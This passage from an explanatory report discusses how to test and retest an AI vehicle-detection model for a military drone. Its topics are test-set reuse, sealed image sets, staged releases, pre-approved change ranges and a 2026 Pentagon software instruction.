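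Testing every update on the same images makes the scores directly comparable, but choosing the version with the highest score favours versions that scored well by luck. Suppose the contractor submits ten versions that are all really 90% accurate. On 1,000 images, their scores would typically vary by about one point either way. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 91.5% on average, and the extra 1.5 points would disappear on new images. The effect would be smaller in practice because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

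Reuse may do less harm than this reasoning suggests. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a public image collection that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but those that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause of the drop. This is reassuring for a programme that is ranking models, but less so for one that has to meet a fixed threshold such as 85%, because scores on the old images greatly overstated performance on the new ones.

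The drone programme could keep two sets of test images, a fixed regression set for every update and a sealed set for major releases. If the sealed set held 3,000 images, testers could open 500 at a time, enough for six releases. Using smaller batches would make each score less precise. A score of 90% on 500 images has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, compared with 1.1 points on all 3,000.

The manual calls for test planning documents to define how the independent test set will grow. Whenever testers add images, they should rerun the last approved model on the enlarged set. Otherwise, they could mistake harder images for a worse model.

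### Fast updates and full retests

If a unit can fly eight test passes a day, a full test of 200 passes takes 25 flying days, or five working weeks. With monthly updates, each version would be out of date before its test finished.

Waiting for the full test also has a downside. Suppose an update would raise the share of vehicles reported in snow from 70% to 90%, and the unit's drones pass 100 vehicles a week. During five weeks of winter testing, the current model would miss about 100 vehicles that the new one would have reported. But if the update has the launcher problem, releasing it immediately could be far worse.

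DOT&E's *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010) already let programmes use a risk analysis to decide how much independent operational testing each software increment needed. This is harder with AI because the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since a small change in training data can introduce a serious fault.

One compromise is to approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the drone, the approved range might cover retraining on footage from the same camera, region and supplier, provided that accuracy does not fall by more than one percentage point for any critical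 vehicle type.

The limit should apply to measured behaviour as well as to the type of change. Testers should compare each update with the last version that passed a full flight test. If they compared it only with the previous version, ten updates could each lose one point and stay within the limit, while the drone lost ten points overall.

Automated regression tests are the compromise that needs the fewest resources, and they should run on every change. DoD requires regression testing when developers build software, when testers examine it, and before it leaves the final rehearsal environment. For an AI component, these tests cover only the conditions in the test set and don't show how analysts respond to the model. A model that produced twice as many false flags might still find every vehicle in the clips, but analysts could start ignoring it.

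Staged release puts the new version on a few drones first. It finds common faults well but can easily miss rare ones. If two drones each pass ten vehicles a week for four weeks, a fault that affects 1% of vehicles has a 45% chance of never occurring (0.99⁸⁰). Even if it occurs, nobody will notice a missed vehicle unless analysts watch the unflagged video. A trial in July also wouldn't test the model in snow. A safer variant is to run the new model in the background while the analyst still sees the old model's flags, if the onboard computer can run both.

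The best arrangement for the drone is probably to run automated tests on every change, release routine updates in stages, and carry out a full flight test once a year and whenever an update falls outside the approved range. Each result would still apply only to the version tested, but testers would gradually learn which conditions cause problems. In a webinar on the developmental test guidebook, CSIAC (2025) similarly distinguished testing, which stays tied to the model, from evaluation, which widens to cover the model's capabilities, limitations and risks.

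### The Accelerated Mission Software instruction

The Pentagon's newest software rules, DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), favour fast updating. They took effect on September 8 and cover nearly all the department's software outside early research. They treat testing as continuous rather than as a final gate, and call for automated feedback on every code change where practical. Operational testers must accept validated automated results as evidence if these are realistic enough. The government must still run periodic independent cyber tests.

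The instruction requires a programme to define measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. This should help the drone programme insist on a regression test. But the instruction doesn't say when a changed model must be retested, and it is unclear whether "before deployment" means before every new version or only before the first. The programme should assume it means every new version, because the benchmark results for version 2 are weak evidence about version 3. Continuous monitoring will also be hard without labelled footage from the field.

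Programmes must also record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software", which clearly covers an AI tool that writes code but not necessarily the drone's own detector. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. This requirement would apply if an AI tool rewrote the code that checks the signatures on model updates, but not if new footage changed the detector's behaviour.

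The instruction's reference list includes the cyber and software test manuals but not the AI test manual, 5000.101. A software team that followed only the listed documents could build a fast, well-tested route for updates without seeing the requirement to set retest triggers. The drone's test plan should cite both the instruction and 5000.101, and the automated system should block any new model file until the lead AI tester has recorded a result for it.
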